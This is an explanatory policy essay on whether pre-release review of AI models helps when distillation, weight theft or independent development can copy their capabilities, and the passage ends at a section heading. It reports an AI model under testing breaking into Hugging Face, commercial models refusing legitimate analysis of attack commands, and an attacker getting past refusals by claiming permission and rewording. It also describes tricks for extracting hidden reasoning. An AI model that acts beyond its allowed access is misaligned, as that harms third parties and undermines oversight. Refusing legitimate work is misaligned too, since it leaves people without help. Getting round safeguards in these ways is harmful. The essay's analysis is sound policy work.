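# Pre-release review of AI models when their capabilities can be copied

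## What pre-release review does and how a model can be copied

Pre-release review is the testing of a finished AI model before the public can use it. The developer, a government or outside evaluators may do the testing, and the results can delay or restrict the release or lead to changes in the model. But a review covers only one model, and other developers can build models with similar abilities through their own research, by obtaining the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. What does a review achieve if it holds back a model because it is good at breaking into computer systems, and a rival releases a similar one some months later without the same protections?

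Something close to this happened in 2026. In April Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software (Just Security, *Too Dangerous to Deploy*). In June the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. On July 16 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), K3 had overtaken Fable 5 on a prominent ranking of models by frontend coding, which is programming the parts of a website that visitors see. K3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights. Moonshot planned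 to publish them by July 27 (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), alleged in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

A ranking for web design is a poor guide to hacking skill, and the agencies did not quantify how much of K3's performance came from Claude. Still, cases like this worry people who doubt the value of review. The US magazine Palladium considered it a severe blow to American AI regulation that an open-weight model with no monitoring was about as powerful as one the government was restricting.

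### What reviewers test and what they can require

Most reviews begin with dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen. Reviewers also look at the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit harmful use. And they may study how the model behaves when it works alone on a long task. In 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* says the episode exposed flaws in the controls around models under test.

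The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is useful because a refusal can hide an ability. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that request, but not whether the model could have written the program. Testing without safeguards also better shows what a copy might do, since whoever copies the model doesn't have to rebuild them.

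A reviewer with enough authority can delay a release, limit it to chosen users, require repairs or refuse it. These measures are sometimes combined. Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview and wanted better ways to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before offering models of that class widely. In June 2026, under government pressure, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). A government's power to require these measures depends on its laws. Under the US executive order of June 2026, the government asks for access to models up to thirty days before release. Habtoor Research says the order creates no compulsory licence, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name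 only.

### How distillation works

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step they assign a probability to every token that could come next. Distillation changes those probabilities in one model, the "student", so that it answers more like a stronger model, the "teacher". The copier writes a large set of prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code, and sends them to the teacher, usually through an API, which lets outsiders send requests and receive answers without holding the weights. It then discards wrong, duplicated or useless answers and trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer. Training adjusts the student's weights in many small steps, which together make the student more likely to give the teacher's answer to the same prompt.

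Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, gave this procedure its usual mathematical form, for machine translation. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, here the negative log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's whole answer:

L(θ) = −log p(ŷ | x; θ) = −Σⱼ log p(ŷⱼ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, ŷ is the teacher's answer, ŷⱼ is the answer's j-th token, and θ stands for the student's weights. If the answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 2.30. If training raises those probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43.

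The only thing this formula needs from the teacher is the text of its answer. An older, word-level form of distillation has the student match the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, which commercial APIs seldom return. For the sequence-level form, Kim and Rush used an approximation to the teacher's single most probable sentence, which in one language pair carried on average 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability. A student with half as many layers, each half as wide, still roughly matched the full system and ran ten times faster. If an API returns random samples instead of the most probable answer, averaging the same loss over many samples estimates how well the student matches the teacher's whole range of answers.

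The experiment is a limited guide to copying today's models, because Kim and Rush owned the teacher, could prompt it with its own training sentences, and wanted one narrow skill. The division of labour between teacher and student does carry over. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, classes the method as data augmentation, since the teacher writes a training set and the student then trains on it in the ordinary way. The student therefore learns from the questions the copier chose to ask and the answers the copier chose to keep. The loss rewards refusing a dangerous request only if the saved answers include refusals, and a copier can filter those out.

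### Answers, reasoning traces and grades

The saved text may consist of final answers alone. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is more useful to a copier on hard problems, where the answer alone gives little hint of how to reach it. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) compared training on traces with training on answers alone, using questions that require reasoning over a lot of evidence. Training on traces that the researchers built by refining the student's own attempts worked better than answer-only training for all four students, which came from two model families. It also worked better than training on the students' unrefined traces. The reasoning therefore helps, but its form matters, because a trace can be too thin to teach anything or so detailed that a small student struggles to learn from it.

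Developers often hide or summarise the traces for this reason, but the protection is incomplete. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes prompts that trick models into revealing their working. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry body's brief, describes a less direct method, in which the copier submits a trace of its own and asks the teacher to criticise and improve it.

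The teacher can also serve as a grader for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training then changes the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. A copier does not need a strong grader for easy tasks, since a few lines of code can check a sum. But for some harder tasks, only a very capable model can judge whether an attempt succeeded. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language while preserving every interconnected feature. When the teacher acts as grader, the student learns from its own attempts and may never see a worked solution by the teacher, so searching the student's output for the teacher's phrases would not reveal the teacher's role in its training.

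That makes it hard to say which models are copies. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay in a newsletter on AI research, describes a chain in which developers use a GPT model to make data for a small document-reading model, use the small model to produce a much larger body of text, and train a third model on that text. The essay leaves open whether the third model is distilled from GPT, and mainly objects that talk of "distillation attacks" gives a standard technique a bad name. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI, Elon Musk answered "Partly." The problem for review is unauthorised distillation, meaning distillation against the wishes of the teacher's developer. CNAS reserves its own term, adversarial distillation, for copying on behalf of foreign adversaries, but a review of the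 original wouldn't cover a domestic rival's copy either.

### Three routes to a rival model

Copying a model through its outputs requires access to that model (the teacher), money for many requests, and a serious in-house development programme. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale, but is one part of a longer training process and can speed up or skip some of its phases (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The copier still needs a base model and the computing power to train it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the quality of the resulting student model depends partly on the number of outputs and the amount of computing power used.

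Distilling a model starts with sending it prompts, which outsiders cannot do while a review keeps the model inside the company. Distillation is therefore the one copying route that a delay blocks completely for as long as it lasts. In practice, some outsiders may still get access. The developer may give the model early to selected users, and at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. Rivals can also keep distilling the developer's older public models in the meantime, which improves their own models but gives them nothing specific to the new one.

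Weights can be stolen as soon as training ends, whether or not the developer releases the model. A thief has to get into the developer's systems, through hacking or an insider, and copy out a file that Toner puts at several terabytes for today's leading models. The thief then has the model's full capabilities and can alter it at will, without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. Security is the defense against theft, and a review that sends copies of the weights to more places could add to the risk.

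Independent development requires no contact with the finished model. It takes researchers, data, computing power and good ideas about training, some of which spread when people change jobs between companies. The cost of this route also drops quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner writes that the best models are getting more expensive to train, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper; a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* says that open models usually reproduce a capability 6 to 18 months after it appears inside a closed laboratory. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies match the leading developers so soon. If she is right, much of this catching up would continue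 even if all unauthorised distillation stopped.

### The sceptical argument

There are objections to government review that have nothing to do with copying. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that no programme can certify a model as safe when its behaviour varies over a nearly infinite range of inputs, and that the costs of compliance would favour established companies. Those points would stand even if nobody could copy anything. The argument from copying grants that the reviewers may do their work well, and runs as follows:

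1. Copying transfers the capability that matters, the one that led reviewers to hold the model back.
2. It happens soon after release.
3. The copies escape the review, and so do without the safeguards that the review secured.
4. So the review buys little.

Training experiments test the first premise most directly. A clean test would train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's data, and compare the results. According to CNAS, outsiders can't do this for the leading Chinese models because they lack access to the base models, the private training data and the distilled data, and because the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is not an adequate substitute. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming tests and worse on abstract puzzles, which we would expect if distillation transferred the first kind of skill more easily,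 but equally if their developers had focused on the more profitable skills. That leaves smaller experiments on public models. Records of detected copying campaigns show how much text the copiers took, which is some evidence of how much they valued it but weaker evidence of what they gained.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly dates and scores, which show how long followers take to match a leader's result and how quickly copiers turn to a new model. CNAS mentions one campaign that switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, although starting to copy a model is far from having a working imitation. Tests of defences are also relevant, because a developer that can make its outputs scarcer or less useful to copiers can delay imitation. However, a measured gap between leader and follower also reflects the follower's own discoveries.

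The third premise depends partly on training and partly on law. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that developers have released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities. Anthropic competes with those developers, so direct tests of the copies are better evidence than its claim. Whether a copy escapes review depends on whose models must be reviewed. A government could require testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, as Just Security's article on Chinese models recommends. A copy offered in that country would then need its own review, but the rule would do much less to control weights that people have already downloaded.

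The three premises support the conclusion only if a limited delay is also worth little. Just Security accepts that withholding Mythos "only buys time" but treats that time as valuable, because defenders can use it to repair software before attackers have an equivalent tool. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". She would use it for measures such as better security for critical infrastructure, screening of synthetic DNA orders and stockpiles of protective equipment, but she warns that it may be too short. The record of models that developers withheld, or that leaked, is the best evidence on whether anyone uses such a buffer well.

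## A simple model of how much delay a review buys

Whether copying defeats a review depends on a few dates: when outsiders first get access to the new model, how long they take to copy it, and how soon a rival would have built something similar anyway. The formula below combines them. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. It counts months from the day a developer finishes an AI model and gives the date of the first rival version, meaning a model with the same dangerous capability that somebody else controls. It has four inputs:

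- G, the review delay, is the number of months by which a review postpones outside access.
- d, the copying time, runs from first outside access until a rival has a working imitation.
- f, the independent catch-up time, is how long a rival would need without any access to the finished model.
- s is the month in which someone steals the weights. If nobody does, s drops out.

Without a review, the developer releases the model at once, and a rival version exists after d, f or s months, whichever is shortest. With a review, distillation can start only in month G. The delay that the review buys is the difference between the two dates:

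delay bought = min(G + d, f, s) − min(d, f, s)

| Case | G | d | f | s | Rival version without review | Rival version with review | Delay bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short review | 1 | 4 | 8 | none | month 4 | month 5 | 1 month |
| Long review | 6 | 4 | 8 | none | month 4 | month 8 | 4 months |
| Fast independent rival | 1 | 4 | 3 | none | month 3 | month 3 | none |
| Early theft | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | month 0.5 | month 0.5 | none |
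| Fast copying | 1 | 1 | 8 | none | month 1 | month 2 | 1 month |

If copying takes four months and independent work takes eight, a one-month review delays the first rival by a full month. A six-month review delays it by only four months, because the independent rival arrives in month eight, while the copiers are still at work. However long the review lasts, the delay can't exceed f − d, which is four months here. If the independent rival needs only three months, it arrives before any copier would have, and the review doesn't change the date. The review also makes no difference if a thief takes the weights two weeks after training ends.

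Fast copying does not shorten the delay that a review causes. A copier who needs one month instead of four still has to wait for the release, so a one-month review still delays the copy by a month. The sceptic's second premise, that copying happens soon after release, therefore doesn't show that a delay is worthless unless there is also theft or rivals can quickly develop the capabilities independently.

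Fast copying also does harm by shortening the period after release when the capability is available only through the developer's own service, with its filters and account checks. This period falls from four months in the short-review case to one month with fast copying. How much that loss matters depends on how well the safeguards work. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the systems. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got his way by rewording the request. This is only one attacker, using models that are no longer the strongest, but it is a reason not to count every month of safeguarded access as safe.

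### Where the formula is too simple

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a fuller model of this kind, with random arrival dates. Each route to a substitute has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, and the first route to succeed sets the date. The rates of independent routes add up. If theft, distillation and independent work would each take a year on average, the first success comes after four months on average, and blocking distillation completely raises that only to six months. Commey also counts a substitute only if it is adequate for a particular task. A rival model might find software flaws as well as the original does but still be unable to carry out an intrusion alone, so d and f can differ between skills.

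The formula overstates the delay a review can produce because it treats f as independent of distillation. Distilling the developer's earlier models also brings rivals closer to the next one. If such copying cuts f from eight months to five while d stays at four, the longest delay any review can produce falls from four months to one. Measured gaps reflect both copying and independent work, so nobody can read f directly from them.

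An announcement can shorten f too. When a developer reports that its unreleased model finds serious flaws in widely used software, rivals learn that such a model can be built and can move people and computing power towards building one. Keeping the review secret would avoid this, but it would also keep the news from the hospitals and utilities that need to prepare.

Copying can also begin before public release, as soon as an early user leaks access. If, in the six-month review, a trial user gives a copier full access in month one, the imitation is ready in month five instead of month eight, and the review delays it by one month instead of four. The US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, partly separates government review from early use. The government gets access before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners",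 whom the government helps to select. The risk from those partners begins only when they get access, but it continues through any further wait before public release.

Finally, delaying a release doesn't limit what the developer does with the model in the meantime. Toner told the Senate that leading companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their own work, including AI research. Accidents can also happen before release. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in identified an internal research model as the main driver, so postponing a public release would not have prevented it.

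### Why followers catch up even without copying

Independent catch-up gets easier as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with two functions. A budget i buys a number of computing operations, b = h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce a level of performance, p = a(b), which depends on how efficient the training methods are. Performance is therefore a(h(i)), and both functions improve over time, so the same budget yields better performance.

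A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Smaller developers can thus reproduce old results, while the largest spenders use the same savings to train better models and stay ahead.

The cost of training a system to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. If both rates hold, the cost of reaching a given accuracy halves about every six and a half months. A developer with a quarter of the leader's budget could then afford the leader's result about 13 months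 later, without copying anything. The rates come from older systems, and the calculation assumes that everyone learns the new methods at once, so the 13-month figure is only illustrative.

Pilz and colleagues use this to argue for oversight. Dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of a few companies that spend heavily on computing power, so a government that monitors those companies can anticipate most of these capabilities. There is then a "critical period" between the discovery of such a capability and its spread to malicious or careless actors, during which the government can restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment. The leading companies can also use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models in other hands can exploit them.

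Pilz and colleagues see several limits to this argument. In some tasks, improvements to a model eventually stop making it more useful, and followers then close the gap. Some fields may favour the attacker whatever the gap; even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. Espionage and published weights let others skip the cost of training. A joint pause by the leading developers would also become harder to sustain as more actors could afford such models. They don't include distillation in the argument, and they treat an API as a form of access that the developer still controls.

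### Adaptation buffers and whether anyone uses them

Toner criticizes attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all, but she arrives at a similar period. Her 2025 essay distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whichever models are strongest at the time, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Training frontier models takes enormous computing clusters, so there are few developers to watch. As a fixed capability gets cheaper, however, controlling it means watching more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

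Toner concludes that restriction can't last, but that a short delay is worth having if people use it to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this preparation adaptation. It reduces the expected harm from a capability for a given degree of spread. Toner's adaptation buffer can begin before the capability exists, as soon as people can clearly foresee it. Friction, such as keeping the strongest models' weights private, lengthens the buffer by postponing its end. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because the buffer can then start earlier. Toner's example of such forecasting is trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

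So a review can lengthen the buffer even when it causes no delay. The fast independent rival from the table arrives in month three whatever the reviewers do. If the developer releases the model on day zero without a review, and outsiders need two months to notice what it can do, defenders have one month to prepare. They have three months if reviewers find the capability on the first day and tell them.

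Whether a month or three is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders have their protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the defenders' exclusive access in years, and μ and λ are the yearly rates at which defenders finish and the adversary succeeds. If defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months, a one-year window works only 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited window is barely better. Commey's baseline values are more favorable to defenders, who need about five months on average, while the adversary needs a little over a year. With these values, a one-month window succeeds about 18 percent of the time and a six-month window about 60 percent. These inputs are assumptions, as nobody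 has measured the real rates.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same contest for software flaws as a race in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait up to nine weeks for everyone to install it. If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, the rates used in the paper give the attacker a working exploit after about seven weeks on average, while the defender ships a patch after about ten. If only the defender has Mythos and the attacker still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs almost twelve weeks. Defenders therefore gain much more from having a better model than attackers do than from a better model that both sides have.

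For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the developer should give defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks if there are two flaws and 12 weeks if there is one. But their game assumes that the attacker stays on the old model until the exclusive access ends. If a rival version appeared in month three, defenders would lose their lead for roughly the last eleven of the 24 weeks. The success rates are also weak evidence, because five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated them from test results.

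Early experience with Mythos supports caution about how well defenders use their time. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and other new models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not yet their repair. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, sees a six-month lag of open models behind closed ones as a possible window for defence, but calls the question of who counts as a defender "the catch". This question matters because, as Commey shows, a well-funded attacker may find a substitute sooner than a small hospital can, in which case restriction leaves the hospital further behind. If the attacker already has a substitute, holding the model back does not hinder that attacker. In that case, the remaining security case for restriction is that it stops less resourceful criminals and avoids a release that nobody can undo.

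In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that restriction gains a few months at most. They want governments to spend on resilience instead, for example by helping schools, hospitals and power companies test their own systems. They worry that a country that relies on restriction will suffer more when a cheaper training method suddenly makes restriction ineffective. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos on a desktop computer. These are good arguments against relying on permanent restriction, but they are weaker against a short review, since the preparations both articles recommend take time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, if done well,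 could give defenders more time.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that the US military should get new models before the public does, even if rivals begin distilling them within days. Developers release new models every four to six months, he argues, so by the time an adversary has copied one and put it to use, the United States is already launching the next. This argument works for a military trying to stay ahead of another military, which in Toner's terms is a frontier target, but a head start helps much less with a fixed capability. A copied model that can break into a hospital's unpatched server can still do so after a better model appears, unless someone has used the better model to fix the server.

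Toner worries that the buffer may be too short, because a new technique could suddenly and greatly improve the hacking ability of models that have already spread, and because infrastructure companies may be very slow to change. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less hopeful that society can adapt as it goes if an AI system escapes its developer's control.

### What a review does besides delay

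A review can also lead to fixes in the product, warn the government and defenders, and hold the developer to account. Copying affects each of these benefits differently.

Repairs protect people from harm through the original model, even if a copy exists elsewhere. They don't make the copy safer unless its developer makes similar repairs or the safeguards somehow carry over in training. Their benefit therefore depends on who uses which version. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter some casual misusers who use the model unmodified. On that view, safeguards are worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct. For example, safeguards obstructed Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in. Commercial models refused to analyse the real attack commands, so the team finished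 the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself.

The warning a review gives defenders is the benefit that best keeps its value when capabilities are copied, and the prospect of copying makes it more urgent. If testers learn that a model can find a certain class of software flaw, defenders can learn what to fix, no matter who builds the next model with that skill. The White House order includes a clearinghouse through which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators share information about software flaws and distribute patches. Commey reports that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, had begun to collect and rank flaws when the White House announced it in July 2026, but that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly they were fixed.

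Accountability concerns the developer's own conduct, so a review can also still provide it after others copy the model's capabilities, though not for a copier outside the government's reach. Toner would have developers disclose test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient, and data on how they use AI internally. She would also protect employees who report dangers. Little of this information overlaps with the trade secrets that help a rival build a model, so fear of copying is a poor reason to withhold it. But a review that starts only when a model is finished comes late for some of these purposes, because the company may already have been using earlier versions in its own research for months.

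## Training experiments on how much capability distillation transfers

The sceptical argument assumes that copying a model transfers the capability that made reviewers hold it back. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes distillation in general as passing skills from large models to small ones "with minimal performance loss." In experiments, however, some student models learned little more than their teacher's writing style, while others came close to its scores on hard problems.

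### From copied style to copied reasoning

In early 2023 many people in the industry thought that open models were about to catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The results looked excellent at first. Human raters who didn't know which model had written each answer judged about 70 percent of the trained models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

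But the same students did no better on tests with fixed answers than they had before the training, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help. The students had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, a student also did so 13 percent of the time before training and 81 percent afterwards, compared with 83 percent for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The students also adopted ChatGPT's confident tone, which seems to have misled raters who lacked the expertise or the time to check the facts.

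Narrow copying worked much better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 20 before training and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on general conversations lowered the student's score to 15, while training on about 6,000 questions and answers written in the style of the test raised it to 27, closing 7 points of the original 11-point gap. Six thousand short answers can't contain much of the knowledge the test covers, so the student probably learned mainly to give brief, direct answers from facts it already had. Gudibande and colleagues likewise think that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of text, and that a modest amount of later training only teaches it to use that knowledge. Larger students did steadily better in their tests, so they advised open developers to build better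 base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

Less than two years later, distillation looked far more powerful. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces, and used it as the teacher for six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The students trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent and R1 itself 79.8 percent. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, scored 9.3 percent. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek took reasoning traces from OpenAI's models to build R1. That dispute doesn't affect the experiment with the smaller students, because their teacher was DeepSeek's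 own model.

Three things had changed since 2023. The training data was much larger and included the working as well as the answers. The students were better to begin with, because developers had pretrained them on far more text, including much more mathematics and code. The task was also different, since a student that knows algebra can learn from examples to check its steps and try another method when one fails, but can't reason its way to a fact it has never read. No experiment changed these three things one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the 2023 result is a poor guide to what a copier can achieve with a strong base model when the goal is a skill such as programming.

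### Anthropic's test on software repair

In October 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment with much stronger models. It took a pretrained Claude model and trained it on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, released that May. The student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The student trained only on summaries of the reasoning, which are what paying customers get, scored 71.8 percent.

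SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a written report of the bug, and it has to change the code to fix it. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. A model usually has to search through files, run the code, make a change, and check the result, so the test is closer to a programmer's work than a mathematics question is.

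The 8.6-point gap amounts to 43 of the 500 faults. If we treat the 500 as a random sample, the choice of faults alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although repeated training runs could differ for other reasons. The absolute scores are less reliable, because OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that some of the tests are flawed and that solutions have leaked into the models' training data. Leaks probably raised both students' scores, so they matter less for the comparison between full and summarised reasoning.

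How much of the teacher's ability did the students acquire? Opus 4.8 itself scores 88.6 percent, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, which takes the figure from Anthropic's documentation. The student with the full reasoning thus reached about 91 percent of its teacher's score. But that is not the share that distillation transferred, because the student could already do some of the work. The share is

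share transferred = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

and it depends heavily on the score before training. If the student started at 40 percent, the full reasoning closed 83 percent of the gap to the teacher and the summaries closed 65 percent. If it started at 65 percent, the figures are 65 and 29 percent. So without the starting score, the experiment is good evidence that reasoning traces help and weak evidence about how much ability distillation transfers in total.

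The starting score might also be misleading. A model fresh from pretraining may fail nearly every task only because it hasn't been trained to open files and run commands in the required format, and a few examples from almost any source would fix that. A better baseline would be the same pretrained model after ordinary training for this kind of work, without the teacher's data.

Anthropic's set-up also differs from a rival's in ways that probably favour the student. The teacher and student came from the same developer, so their pretraining may have been similar, and an outsider can't normally see the teacher's full reasoning. But a determined rival would keep improving its model after distillation.

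The value of the traces also seems to vary between skills. For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic ran related tests by training base models on transcripts from real use of its products. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarising the reasoning clearly reduced how much these models gained in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Perhaps biology tests depend more on facts, which survive in a summary or in the final answer, while programming and hacking depend more on the order in which a model tries things. If so, a model that reviewers hold back for its biological knowledge might be easier to copy from answers alone than one they hold back for hacking. In the same report, a copying campaign counts as successful only if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in one of these fields. A company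 with thousands of paying customers could have trouble noticing so few transcripts.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning compared

A rival that can train large models can also use reinforcement learning, so the most important experiment for a review compares distillation with what the rival could have done alone. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for mathematics, with eight open base models from three families.

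Each student got the same questions for both kinds of training. In distillation, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (a smaller model for the smallest student) wrote one worked solution per question, and the student trained on those solutions. In reinforcement learning, the student tried the questions itself and a program checked its final answers. Five students, each with at most 3 billion parameters, also had distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score on three mathematics tests, one of school-level word problems and two of harder problems.

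| Student (parameters) | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
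| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7 billion) | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | not tested |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for seven of the eight students, all except Qwen2.5-Math. Combining the two methods beat either one alone for all five students that received both. Qwen2.5-Math answered questions by writing a short computer program and then making up the program's output. This often gave the right answer, so reinforcement learning strengthened the behavior. The teacher's solutions contained no such programs, and distillation removed this behavior.

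How much the teacher contributed depends on whether the student would otherwise have received reinforcement learning. Distillation alone raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score by 7.1 points, but adding it to reinforcement learning raised the final score by only half a point, too little to mean much. The Llama student of the same size gained 17.6 points from distillation alone and 6.2 points when it was added to reinforcement learning. The Gemma student gained more from distillation when it was added to reinforcement learning (6.8 points) than when it was used alone (2.9 points). All three Qwen students that received both kinds of training gained little from adding distillation. They belong to the same family as the teacher and already did well for their size, so the teacher may have had less to teach them.

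For a review, the relevant number is how much distillation adds to reinforcement learning. If a rival would reach 72.6 percent alone and 73.1 percent with the teacher's help, denying it access to the teacher would slow it down very little. In the delay formula, its independent catch-up time is about as short as its copying time.

DeepSeek's results, however, favour distillation. It also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and that version scored 47.0 percent on the AIME. The version trained on R1's traces scored 72.6 percent. The results most likely disagree because the teachers were different. R1 was far larger than its student and had learned to reason at length, while Javaheri and colleagues used teachers that were at most about nine times the size of their students and wrote a single solution per question. Someone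 who distils a frontier model into a weaker one is closer to DeepSeek's situation, but the weaker model has less to learn from the frontier model as it catches up.

### Why distillation widens what a student can solve

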